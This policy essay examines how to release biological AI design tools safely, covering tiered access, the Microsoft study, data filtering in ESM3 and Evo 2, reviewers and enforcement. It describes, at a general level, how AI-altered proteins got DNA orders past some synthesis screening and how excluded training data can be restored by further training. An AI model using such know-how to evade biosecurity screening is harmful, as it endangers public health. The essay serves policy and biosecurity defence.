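A three-person company in Nairobi with no publications asks for a copy of the full model to train further on its own data. Someone from the group looks up the company, holds a video call with the founders and asks why hosted access isn't enough. Under NTI's checks, a reasonable explanation can replace a publication record, so the company can qualify. The founders complete a training module, if there is one, and sign a licence that forbids them to share the model. If the platform allowed further training on the hosted model, the group could offer that first, and the company might not need a copy.

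The journal's reviewers receive the code and weights in confidence. A rival laboratory that wants to reproduce the results also gets the full model once it passes the checks, because Carter and Butchello count reproducibility as a legitimate reason for access. The group refuses another applicant who gives a free email address, names no institution and doesn't answer questions, but it explains what is missing and lets the applicant try again.

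A year later, experiments show that the method also works on a virus that causes disease, so the group moves the tool to level 4. The group suspends each hosted account until the user has passed an identity check and given a reason for using the tool. New applicants for the full model need a documented project. The company in Nairobi still has its copy. The group can tell the founders about the new risk and remind them of the licence, but it can't take the model back.

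### The Microsoft study in *Science*

Microsoft worked with DNA makers, including Twist Bioscience, to test DNA synthesis screening against AI-generated designs. They found that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get the corresponding DNA orders past some screening systems. According to Microsoft Research, the work also produced a stronger screening system. Other screeners needed the details to improve their own systems, but the same details could have helped someone evade screening.

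Before the team released its first report, reviewers argued at length over what it could safely contain. James Diggans of Twist told the National Academies workshop that their opinions ranged widely and depended on how much risk each reviewer would tolerate. He said the most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins to find out how dangerous they were.

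Leaving out information also made the work harder to publish. *Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wasn't surprised, since the team had left out details partly to prevent bad actors from replicating the designs.

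*Science* published the study in October 2025 and agreed to put its sensitive data and software under tiered access. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS decides how much to share with each person. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

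One of Carter and Butchello's case studies illustrates how such tiers can work. An unnamed small organisation had very similar material, a tool and datasets from a study of synthesis screening. It planned to decide which material people could have based on whether it had verified their identity, whether they had some affiliation with the life sciences, and whether they could explain why they wanted access. Users would also sign an agreement, with terms that depended on the material.

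Tiered access makes disagreements between reviewers easier to resolve. If a dataset can only be printed or cut, a worried reviewer will ask to cut it. With tiers, the reviewer can ask for stricter conditions instead, and other scientists can still apply to see the data. Reviewers may still disagree about the tier, and Diggans asked for a shared vocabulary and more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant hazard.

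The case is a good precedent for journals, but it was easy in some respects. Few people need data on the weaknesses of screening, whereas thousands might apply for a popular design tool, and most laboratories can't endow a programme to handle the applications.

### ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale changed the model itself. Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that the company first tests a model internally on relevant tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure or fitness (how well a variant functions), and that these tests cover areas of concern such as viral proteins. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or misuse easier, and whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks. If the model needs safeguards, the company can restrict the API, filter sequences, limit access to vetted partners or release the model in stages.

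The company left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for ESM3's open version, including some from select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most strictly. It also filtered out keywords related to pathogens. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness. Sofroniew acknowledged that many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that the tool was now less useful to them. The company would keep considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

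The outside experts agreed fairly easily, unlike the reviewers of the Microsoft study. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. That instruction probably helped, but it also discourages reviewers from considering how dangerous an open model might become in a few years, when its developer can no longer withdraw it.

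Evo 2's developers instead excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data but kept bacteriophages, so other scientists could still use the model to design phages. This choice preserved a promising medical use better than a ban on all viral data would have. But the developers also released the weights to everyone, so they had to rely on the excluded data to prevent misuse, rather than on checks on users as they could with a managed tool.

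### What would justify open weights

Developers have sometimes cited data exclusion to justify releasing weights openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also say developers rely on it to prevent misuse. But data exclusion is rare, since Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological models other than large language models.

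In October 2026, the institute, part of the British government, published a careful test of data exclusion, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team trained versions of ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3, from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained without certain viral proteins. The broadest exclusion covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, and the narrowest covered only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

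The team tested each model on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Exclusion made the models worse at these tasks for viral proteins, with larger models affected more. Performance on other proteins barely changed, and improved slightly on the folding task at some model sizes.

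Leaving out all viral proteins mainly weakened the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. With all the data, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations much better than the smallest one. Without viral proteins, the models kept 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The loss varied across virus families, however, so a developer can't assume that leaving out data has removed the particular ability that worries a reviewer.

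The protection was not durable, because further training on the excluded kind of data restored the lost performance with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that data exclusion can selectively suppress a capability but isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the model or the data. They trained only one model family, with one run for each version, and measured prediction scores, not the ability to cause harm. They also restricted their own release, publishing the paper but withholding the weights, the filtered data and the code for further training.

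Earlier work on language models seemed more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls data exclusion a promising layer of defence for open-weight models. Stephen Casper, who worked on the study, said in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" and that attempts at further training did not change this. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even this more resistant safeguard would be cheap to undo for someone with suitable data.

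A safeguard should therefore count towards open release only if it would still work against a capable person with the weights, a realistic budget and all the public data. Excluding data from training fails this test when the data are online, so the standard should grade such an open model as though its developers had included them. If the missing data are scarce and under access controls, exclusion should count for more. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this approach, since their models didn't readily generalise to virus families missing from the training data.

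Outside testers should try to undo a safeguard before any open release that relies on it. They could give the developer the details of the attempt and publish only whether the safeguard held.

Data exclusion is more dependable in a hosted tool, because users can't retrain the model unless the API lets them. But it still makes the tool worse for people who study viruses. A developer could instead host two versions, a filtered one for everybody and a complete one for users who pass the checks. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that could make this cheaper, in which developers confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and then remove that part from the public version. If a developer also releases the public version's weights, that version has to pass the same test as any other open model.

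### Copies that escape and tools that come whole

At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase objected that a product is out of its developer's control once anybody has access. This holds for copies, and the risk grows quickly with their number. If each holder of a model independently had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 10 holders, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500.

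A level 2 model that thousands of people have downloaded will probably become public, even if the licence forbids sharing. A standard should put a tool at level 2 only if an eventual leak would be tolerable. Registration would still help a little, because it slows the spread and gives the developer a list of people to warn if a problem appears. At levels 3 and 4, developers should keep the number of copies small and offer a protected environment to people who need to work with the weights.

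Brase's doubts about releasing a biological design system bit by bit are also fair, since splitting it into code, data and weights may achieve nothing. But the developer can still choose who uses the system, for what purpose and on whose computers. Carter and Butchello describe another US national laboratory that has fully published some of its datasets and tools, plans to share its AI design systems with vetted collaborators, and lets outsiders use its integrated laboratory systems only in person and under supervision. The laboratory keeps each system whole and sets stricter conditions for the more capable ones.

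### Unequal access and hosting platforms

Carter and Butchello say that checks on users' legitimacy are often biased against people at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a small institute may have no institutional email address, few publications and no grant, and an automated check would reject such a person. One expert they interviewed wanted a human to make these decisions. Another feared that some scientists would avoid identifying themselves, because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

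NTI replies that a tool can be open without being accessible. People who download a model still need suitable computers and enough skill to run it. A hosted tool supplies the computing power and can have a simple interface, so it may reach more people than a downloadable version of the same model. Several of the experts cited Galaxy, a public site where scientists can use bioinformatics tools, as an example.

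This answer works well for people who want to use a tool as it is, especially at level 2, where hosted access requires no checks. It is less convincing for scientists who want to examine how a model works or modify it heavily. They also have to trust that the host won't change its rules or shut the service down. From level 3 upwards, hosted users need an affiliation too, so the bias returns for the tools that matter most. A standard should at least require developers to accept other evidence from people without the usual credentials, and to give reasons when they refuse. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources for input while the rules are still being written.

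Small groups can hardly run all these checks themselves, which is the main argument for shared platforms. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) already proposed one. Some of what such a platform would need already exists. Developers on Hugging Face can make users register and accept a licence before they download a model, and companies such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio sell access to biological tools through simple interfaces. Staff at Dryad, a repository for research data, check every submission and send authors elsewhere if their data need tighter control. Each of these services could apply part of NTI's table, though none exists mainly to prevent misuse of biological AI.

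A platform for an existing community has an advantage for tools at levels 3 and 4, because a funder or research network already knows many of the users and their projects. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its tools. Lower-risk tools would suit a general platform, where users could compare many similar models. A US national laboratory would have the staff and computers to run a platform, but some foreign scientists might find it difficult to take part.

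A shared platform would apply the same checks to every applicant, and users would have to prove who they are only once. Wrongly rejecting a scientist would do more harm, however, because they would lose access to every tool on the platform. The platform would therefore need a quick appeals process run by someone who had no part in the original decision.

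## Who writes the standard, who reviews, and at what stage

In April 2024, four organisations warned the commission that a standard focused on publication would come too late. They were the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs. Writing on their behalf, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, agreed that somebody should write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models. But they expected a large emphasis on what to publish to be "a failed strategy", for these reasons:

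- By the time developers want to publish, they have already shared the dangerous information with collaborators and across devices, often without security measures.
- Publishers don't want to decide what is too hazardous to print, and have often asked governments to decide earlier.
- The government can review a project before anybody funds or starts it, as experts had already recommended for the riskiest virology.

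If all of this were true of biological AI tools, it would make more sense to put conditions on grants and leave releases alone.

### Does review at publication come too late?

The H5N1 bird flu controversy shows that information can spread before publication. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta how a laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. The US government's advisers considered the work only after Fouchier's team had submitted a paper to *Science*. According to Lewis and colleagues, late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because bad actors learn from a public row which approaches experts find most dangerous.

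A model is harder to leak than an idea, because a conference audience can remember an experiment's main result but not a model's weights. Until the developers release the weights, only the team and perhaps a few collaborators have copies. One of them could still leak the model, but the risk is far smaller than with an open download.

Review before release also prevents more of the harm from software than from laboratory work. An experiment that makes a virus more contagious is dangerous as soon as someone does it, because the virus could escape, and a review of the finished paper comes too late to prevent that. Training a model can't infect anyone, and most of the danger comes from what other people do with the model, which a check just before release can still prevent.

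A journal's check often comes too late, because a tool's weights may already be online. Review therefore has to come before the first release of any part of the tool.

Some publishers are reluctant, but not all. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". On the other hand, when the US Department of Health and Human Services asked *PNAS* not to publish a 2005 paper on the milk supply's vulnerability to deliberate poisoning, the journal published it anyway and defended the decision in an editorial. At the National Academies workshop in 2025, Richard Sever said that journals can and should be gatekeepers.

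Editors who don't want to judge a hazard themselves can still check that someone else has. In its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer asks authors whether regulations on such research apply to their study and, if so, which authority approved it and under what reference number. A journal could ask authors for a tool's risk level in the same way.

Earlier review is possible for some research. Three British funders began checking grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, but said little publicly about how. A US policy of March 2012 required agencies to review the research they funded, including new proposals, for dual-use risks. The workload looked manageable. Holtcamp reports that investigators at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) screened 3,444 progress summaries and flagged 2.9%. In a second survey,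 they flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations, all of which were cleared on closer review.

A grant application for a biological AI tool can describe the training data and the purpose, but not how well the model will work. For example, a reviewer could only guess whether a proposed broad genome model would produce working designs. The 2012 policy also covered only government-funded research, so a similar rule for tools would miss tools that companies fund themselves. Funders can get developers to think about risk early, but someone still has to decide about release once the tool exists.

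### What journals have done with the power to refuse

Journal editors gave themselves a role in biosecurity in 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States. After a workshop at the National Academy of Sciences that January, editors, scientists and officials wrote the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories, who included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They also agreed that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should modify it or the journal should reject it.

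Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to head off government regulation. The editors had claimed a power without agreeing on criteria for when to use it.

The H5N1 papers were the hardest case. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered Fouchier's paper and a similar one that Yoshihiro Kawaoka had submitted to *Nature*. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend removing key details and giving them only to researchers who needed them. The authors and journals agreed, though the law didn't require them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked.

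No such plan worked. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The NSABB then reversed its recommendation after considering revised manuscripts. Its members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was also no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to do it. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to decide who should get the details.

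US policy made a compromise harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 directive gave the government only two options for fundamental research, leaving it open or classifying it. Faced with that choice, editors almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety. In 2012, nobody was willing to run the kind of tiered access that IBBIS now runs for the Microsoft study.

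*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists other contested papers that journals decided to publish, which covered the 1918 influenza virus, another bird flu and horsepox. It also describes a few exceptions, in which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left key gene sequences out of the two botulinum toxin papers and another journal rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax.

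The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the leading journals in the field, set up a committee after the H5N1 affair to discuss papers that editors flag. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that by 2025 ASM had not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity concerns, although it had asked authors for changes.

A record with no rejections is hard to interpret. The committee may be good at fixing papers, or it may approve nearly everything. Researchers with the most worrying results may also have chosen not to submit them. Independent experts could settle this by judging the same manuscripts without knowing the committee's decisions, but nobody has published such a comparison.

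A more basic weakness of the ASM approach for AI tools is that cutting dangerous details from a paper has no effect on model weights that are already online.

### Preprint servers and conference checklists

Preprint servers receive many papers before journals do. Musunuri and colleagues note that a few servers host most life-science preprints, so screening there could have a large effect for little effort. The two best known, bioRxiv and medRxiv, belong to the non-profit openRxiv. According to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), human experts screen possible dual-use research of concern, including purely computational work with biosecurity risks. The organisation has also set up a working group on *in silico* (computer-based) research and consulted it on AI.

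The screeners sometimes decide that a paper would be better shared after peer review. They relied heavily on this option during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the two servers posted more than 20,000 papers on the disease in little over a year. In *The Story behind the Science*, Sever (2026) recalls that they received dubious computational papers predicting that alternative medicines would work, so to be fair to everyone, they excluded all purely computational predictions of COVID-19 treatments. One eminent biologist called the team "wimps", but most scientists approved.

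This shows that a preprint server can apply a simple rule to thousands of papers under pressure. But that rule was meant to stop false medical claims, for which peer review is a sensible remedy. Peer review wouldn't work well for dangerous design tools, because reviewers mainly check whether a tool works, and a dangerous tool is worse if it does. Preprint servers would need a different response to these tools, such as posting the paper once the developers have put the weights under managed access.

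Many developers of biological AI tools also publish at machine-learning conferences, which have their own rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks authors in its code of ethics to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use. Authors also fill in a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) include a completed checklist in *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence–structure co-design*. Their method combines existing models to design proteins, DNA and RNA that bind to chosen targets. They answered "N/A" to the safeguards question, partly because they were not releasing a new pretrained model or a scraped dataset, though they plan to release the code if the paper is accepted. Elsewhere in the checklist, they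 acknowledge that design methods like theirs may have dual-use implications.

There is no sign that this method is hazardous, and the answer is reasonable given the wording of the question. But anyone who built a dangerous workflow out of harmless parts could give the same answer. The checklist also leaves authors to decide what counts as high risk, without a scale or worked examples.

Conferences could do more. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors who submit datasets to one of its tracks to include machine-readable information on responsible use, and it could add a field for a tool's risk level in the same way. ICML, another large conference, based its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and in 2024 asked reviewers to take them into account, so a change at NeurIPS might spread. Restricted access needn't conflict with the checklist, because the checklist's guidance on reproducibility allows models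 to be available only to registered users.

### What each reviewer knows and misses

Six kinds of organisation could check a tool before or during its release. The table lists what each would usually know, what might distort its judgement, and which tools it would miss.

| Reviewer | What it knows | Incentives | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The plan, the intended data and the budget | Wants useful results and no scandal | Privately funded tools; changes after the grant |
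| University or other institution | The people and facilities; sometimes the details of the work | Wants grants and prestige, but also fears liability | Independent developers; companies without a review committee |
| Developer | Almost everything about the tool, but often little about biological weapons | Wants users, citations or revenue | Risks it doesn't recognise or prefers to ignore |
| Preprint server | The manuscript and its links | Wants to post quickly and keep scientists' trust | Tools without a preprint; tools already online |
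| Journal or conference | The manuscript, reviewers' opinions and sometimes the code | Wants important, reproducible papers | Earlier releases; papers that go elsewhere after a rejection |
| Hosting site | The files, the description and the number of downloads | Wants many uploads and users | Tools on company or personal websites |

Developers know the most about a tool and have the strongest reasons to release it. At the workshop, Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), which funds, builds and hosts biological models, said that funders are worse placed to analyse risks than the researchers who build the systems. Imperiale agreed that researchers are experts in their own work, but said they often don't see how others could misuse it. Like most biologists, Imperiale hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until joining the NSABB. Developers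 should therefore supply the facts about a tool, but someone else should make the final judgement when the tool is risky.

It is harder to say who should be responsible. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore thought government funders might lack the motivation or expertise to write guidance and would look to research institutions for it. Institutions have biosafety committees, but Ron Atlas, a former president of ASM, told Holtcamp that these consider laboratory safety, not dual use. Journals would like governments to decide. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad warned against making researchers responsible for running a tiered system. Because everyone expects someone else to act, the decision falls to the developer by default.

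Some funders have agreed to do part of the reviewing. In June 2024, NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact with three founding signatories. According to NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), the signatories promise to review biosecurity and biosafety before they fund a project and to assess afterwards whether researchers follow good practice. They also promise to draw up plans for doing this, to put a person or team in charge, and to share what they learn with other funders.

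For biological AI tools, the assessment after funding may be the more valuable promise, because a tool's abilities become clear at that stage. But the compact is voluntary and began with only three funders. It was written for life-science research in general, so each signatory still has to decide what counts as good practice for releasing a model.

A workable process could divide the job like this:

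1. In the grant application, the developer describes the training data, the intended capabilities and the planned form of release. If the tool may reach level 3 or 4, the funder includes money for testing and hosted access.
2. After training, and before any part of the tool becomes public, the developer tests it, proposes a risk level and records the reasons.
3. An independent panel decides on tools that the developer places at level 3 or 4, and on doubtful ones.
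4. Preprint servers, journals, conferences and hosting sites check that the record exists and that the release matches it.

The first step costs little and can prevent an expensive mistake. A developer who learns about the restrictions only after training may have no money left to host the tool and will be tempted to argue for a lower level. Companies without grants would start at the second step.

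Gibson suggested that researchers could register a risk analysis with a funder, an institution or a preprint server and get academic credit for it. The record in the second step could work the same way, with the level and access conditions public and any hazardous details confidential. Other participants proposed registering computational projects before they begin, even low-risk ones. This would give reviewers more warning, but researchers would have to file paperwork for thousands of harmless projects, and nobody could say how it would work for developers outside institutions.

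The panel resembles the independent group that the commission's staff listed as a separate option. Hopkins and colleagues supported such a group but wanted the commission to define its tasks first, so that its members would have the right experience. They also wanted quick assessments for most tools and rigorous ones for a few. If developers released 400 tools in a year and 5% needed rigorous assessment, the panel would have 20 cases. A small paid staff could handle that many, but it is probably too many for volunteers expected to answer within weeks.

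### Why a shared rule matters

Suppose ten groups have each built a similar hazardous tool that should not be released. Each group considers the decision carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one releases the tool is therefore about 65%, and one release is enough to make it available to everyone.

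The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the outcome depends on the party most optimistic about acting, which is also the most likely to be mistaken. The problem gets worse as the number of parties grows, even if they all mean well. With 20 groups in the example, the chance of a release would be 88%.

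The same reasoning applies to journals. If each journal makes its own judgement, the least cautious one effectively sets the policy, because an author rejected by one can try the next. Imperiale worried that researchers would keep trying until they found a willing journal.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think. A shared standard is a practical way to do that, and it helps even if some groups ignore it. If seven of the ten groups follow a standard that correctly rules out release, and the other three still decide for themselves, the chance of a release falls from 65% to 27%.

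A veto creates the opposite problem. If a harmless tool needs approval from ten reviewers, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 65% of the time. The reviewers of the Microsoft study nearly had such a veto. A majority vote avoids both problems. If five panel members each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time.

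Real panel members are less independent than this. They read the same documents and may share the same wrong assumption, so their error rate would be higher. A mistake in a shared rule would likewise lead everyone who follows it to make the same wrong decision. The standard therefore needs a quick way to correct mistakes and an appeals process for developers who think their tool was misjudged.

Organisations are already writing their own rules. Patangay said CZI had struggled to find guidance on what to release, and had built a risk framework for biological models with help from outside experts. Brase said Lawrence Livermore also lacked the tools and policies to make such decisions consistently. The longer each organisation uses its own system, the harder it will be to persuade them all to adopt a common one.

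### Who should write it

The body that writes the standard needs to understand both biology and AI, and should have little to gain from a strict or a lenient rule. It also has to work quickly and be acceptable outside its own country. The table gives a rough judgement of six candidates.

| Possible author | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US science agencies | High between them | Mixed; they fund and build tools | Slow | Low to moderate |
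| NIST and its AI centre | High on testing, lower on biology | Fairly good, but subject to changes of government | Moderate | Moderate |
| National Academies | High | High | Slow | Fairly high |
| Journals | High on publishing, uneven on security | Mixed; they benefit from publishing | Fast | Fairly high |
| IBBIS or another international body | High on biosecurity | Fairly good, but dependent on donors | Potentially fast | Potentially high |
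| Formal standards organisation, such as ISO | Depends on who takes part | Mixed; companies can be influential | Slow | High |

The science agencies that the commission's staff named could make following a standard a condition of their grants, which gives them more influence than most of the others. But government policy in this field moves too slowly to keep up with tools that change every few months. Berns noted that the 2012 policy on dual-use research implemented a recommendation the NSABB had made six years earlier.

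NIST is better suited to writing the tests than the whole standard. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates advanced AI models, and measurement is NIST's traditional job. Hopkins and colleagues wanted an agency such as NIST to set up a consortium of government, industry and academia, with safeguards against companies' conflicts of interest. In 2024, they also thought it unclear whether any US agency had the authority to audit models, but NIST doesn't need that authority to write good tests.

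The National Academies have the best claim to independence, but they can only advise. Their 2004 report on dual-use research recommended a role for university biosafety committees, and Atlas said in 2012 that the scientific community had not widely accepted the idea. In 2003, by contrast, the journal editors went from a workshop to a public statement in about five weeks, partly because they left the difficult definitions for later.

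A purely American standard would leave a gap because developers in 76 countries make these tools. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* quotes Atlas as saying of the 2003 statement that "It can't be done by one country alone". Participants in the 2025 workshop likewise suggested working with other countries to avoid US-centric guidelines. Hopkins and colleagues wanted an international forum that went beyond the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China matters most because it is the main producer of these models besides the United States.

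Many countries also have little oversight that a new standard could build on. Musunuri and colleagues compared the ten countries that had published the most research on COVID-19, using an index that scores active oversight of dual-use research and screening of DNA orders. The United States scored 50 out of 100, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia scored 33.3 each. China, Italy, India, Spain, Germany and France scored zero. The scores are from the index's 2019 edition, and some countries may have improved since, but a standard that relied on every university having a working dual-use committee would fail in much of the world.

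IBBIS has practical experience that the other candidates lack, because it already decides who may see the sensitive parts of the Microsoft study. But it is small, and it would have a conflict of interest if it alone decided which tools needed an access programme and then ran that programme. Some governments may also regard IBBIS as an American project because NTI helped set it up. ISO, the international standards organisation, has members from most countries, including China, but its standards typically take about three years to write.

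A temporary international working group is probably best placed to write the standard, with IBBIS or a similar body as its secretariat. Workshop participants also favoured an authoritative working group that would begin with the highest-risk activities. The group should include developers, virologists, security experts, funders and editors, with no profession in the majority. NIST and its counterparts in other countries could supply the tests. Funders and journals could adopt the first version within a year, and ISO could later turn the stable parts into a formal standard.

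Whether Chinese developers would join is uncertain and may depend more on relations between the two governments than on the standard's text. Inviting them before the first draft would help, because people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

### How to revise it

The parts of the standard will become outdated at different speeds. The definition of publishing and the procedure for review should last for years. The list of worrying properties will need occasional additions. The thresholds and worked examples may need changes several times a year as better tools appear. They should go in a separate annex that a small committee can update without revising the rest of the standard.

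The committee could review the annex every six months and make urgent changes within two weeks. Panel members, developers and outside researchers should be able to request an urgent change, for instance after an experiment shows that a class of models can do something new. The committee would publish its reasons in general terms and keep hazardous details confidential.

When the standard changes, developers of hosted tools that are already released should apply the new level within a set period, such as three months. Developers can't recall copies of an open tool, but a higher level should apply to its next version and to any tools derived from it. Each record should therefore state which version of the standard the developer used.

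Revision should also remove restrictions. If a better tool has been openly available for two years, there may be little point in still restricting the older one. Committees find removing rules harder than adding them, because they get blamed if something goes wrong after they relax a rule but hardly get blamed if a rule slows research. One solution is to have every restriction in the annex lapse after two years unless the committee votes to renew it and explains why.

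Musunuri and colleagues point out that many assumptions behind dual-use oversight remain untested, and recommend checking whether scientists interpret the rules correctly. The committee could compare the risk levels that developers propose with the panel's decisions. If developers keep proposing level 2 for tools that the panel places at level 3, either the wording is unclear or the developers are understating the risk of their own tools. To tell which, the committee could ask scientists with no stake in the tools to assign levels from the same descriptions.

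## How the standard could be enforced

A developer who ignored the standard today would break no law. Enforcement therefore depends either on a new legal duty or on others withholding something the developer wants, such as journal publication, a grant or a place to post the tool. The table lists eight instruments in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Penalty | Who escapes |
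|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Signatories | The signatory's own judgement | Embarrassment | Everyone else, and signatories who change their minds |
| Journal or conference condition | Authors who want to appear there | Submission | Rejection or retraction | Developers who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| Hosting-site terms | People who upload files | An upload or a complaint | Removal, loss of the account | Developers with their own websites |
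| Licence | Users who accept it | A breach | Loss of access, a lawsuit | Anonymous users, and the developer |
| Funding condition | Grant recipients, often with their whole institution | An application, an award or a planned release | Loss of current and future funding | Privately funded developers |
| Export control | People who send controlled items or information abroad | A transfer | Fines, prison | In the US, anyone who publishes openly |
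| Statute | Whoever the legislature names | A defined capability or release | Fines, court orders | Developers abroad |
| Liability | Developers whom victims can identify and sue | Harm | Damages | Developers who are untraceable, bankrupt or abroad |

### Pledges, publishing venues, hosts and licences

In 2023, fifteen technology companies endorsed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which included testing models before release. According to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), AI companies assess their own compliance with such promises and face no consequences if they withdraw one. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause or stop in certain circumstances with reporting and plans for reducing risk.

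In March 2024, more than 90 protein designers pledged, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but nobody checks whether they do. Pledges are most useful before a standard has any legal force, because willing developers can try out the rules and report which ones don't work.

A journal or conference can reject a paper, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student but hardly at all to a company that already has customers. It can also retract a paper that broke its rules, but retraction doesn't remove the model's weights from the internet.

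A hosting site can act on tools that no journal editor sees. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on abusive forum posts, but people had already copied it. A host that waits for complaints will usually act too late to prevent copying. To enforce the standard, a host would have to ask for a tool's risk level before making the files public, and hold back anything at level 3 or 4 that lacks the right access conditions. The developer could still post the files on a personal website, though fewer people would find them there.

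Licences bind users rather than developers, so a developer who wants to ignore the standard can choose a permissive one. Even a strict licence may be hard to enforce in the United States, where it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process produces them rather than a person. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract generally doesn't bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

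### US funding conditions

Federal agencies can attach conditions to research grants without a new law, and universities take those conditions seriously because universities depend on the money. The US government has rewritten its grant conditions for dangerous biology research twice since 2024, but neither version controls the release of biological AI tools.

The U.S. Government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research mentioned computational work only in a section of voluntary guidance. That section encouraged institutions to oversee research, regardless of who funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions were supposed to weigh the benefits and risks, consider whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share results and datasets responsibly. The policy's penalties, which included losing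 current and future federal funding, applied only to violations of the mandatory sections.

Some institutions went further than they had to. For example, the Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, included purely computational work in its January 2025 policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. But a university that ignored the guidance faced no penalty.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace it. The new policy, a White House document dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months late. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it on 28 July in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). The policy binds every federal agency that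 funds life-science research.

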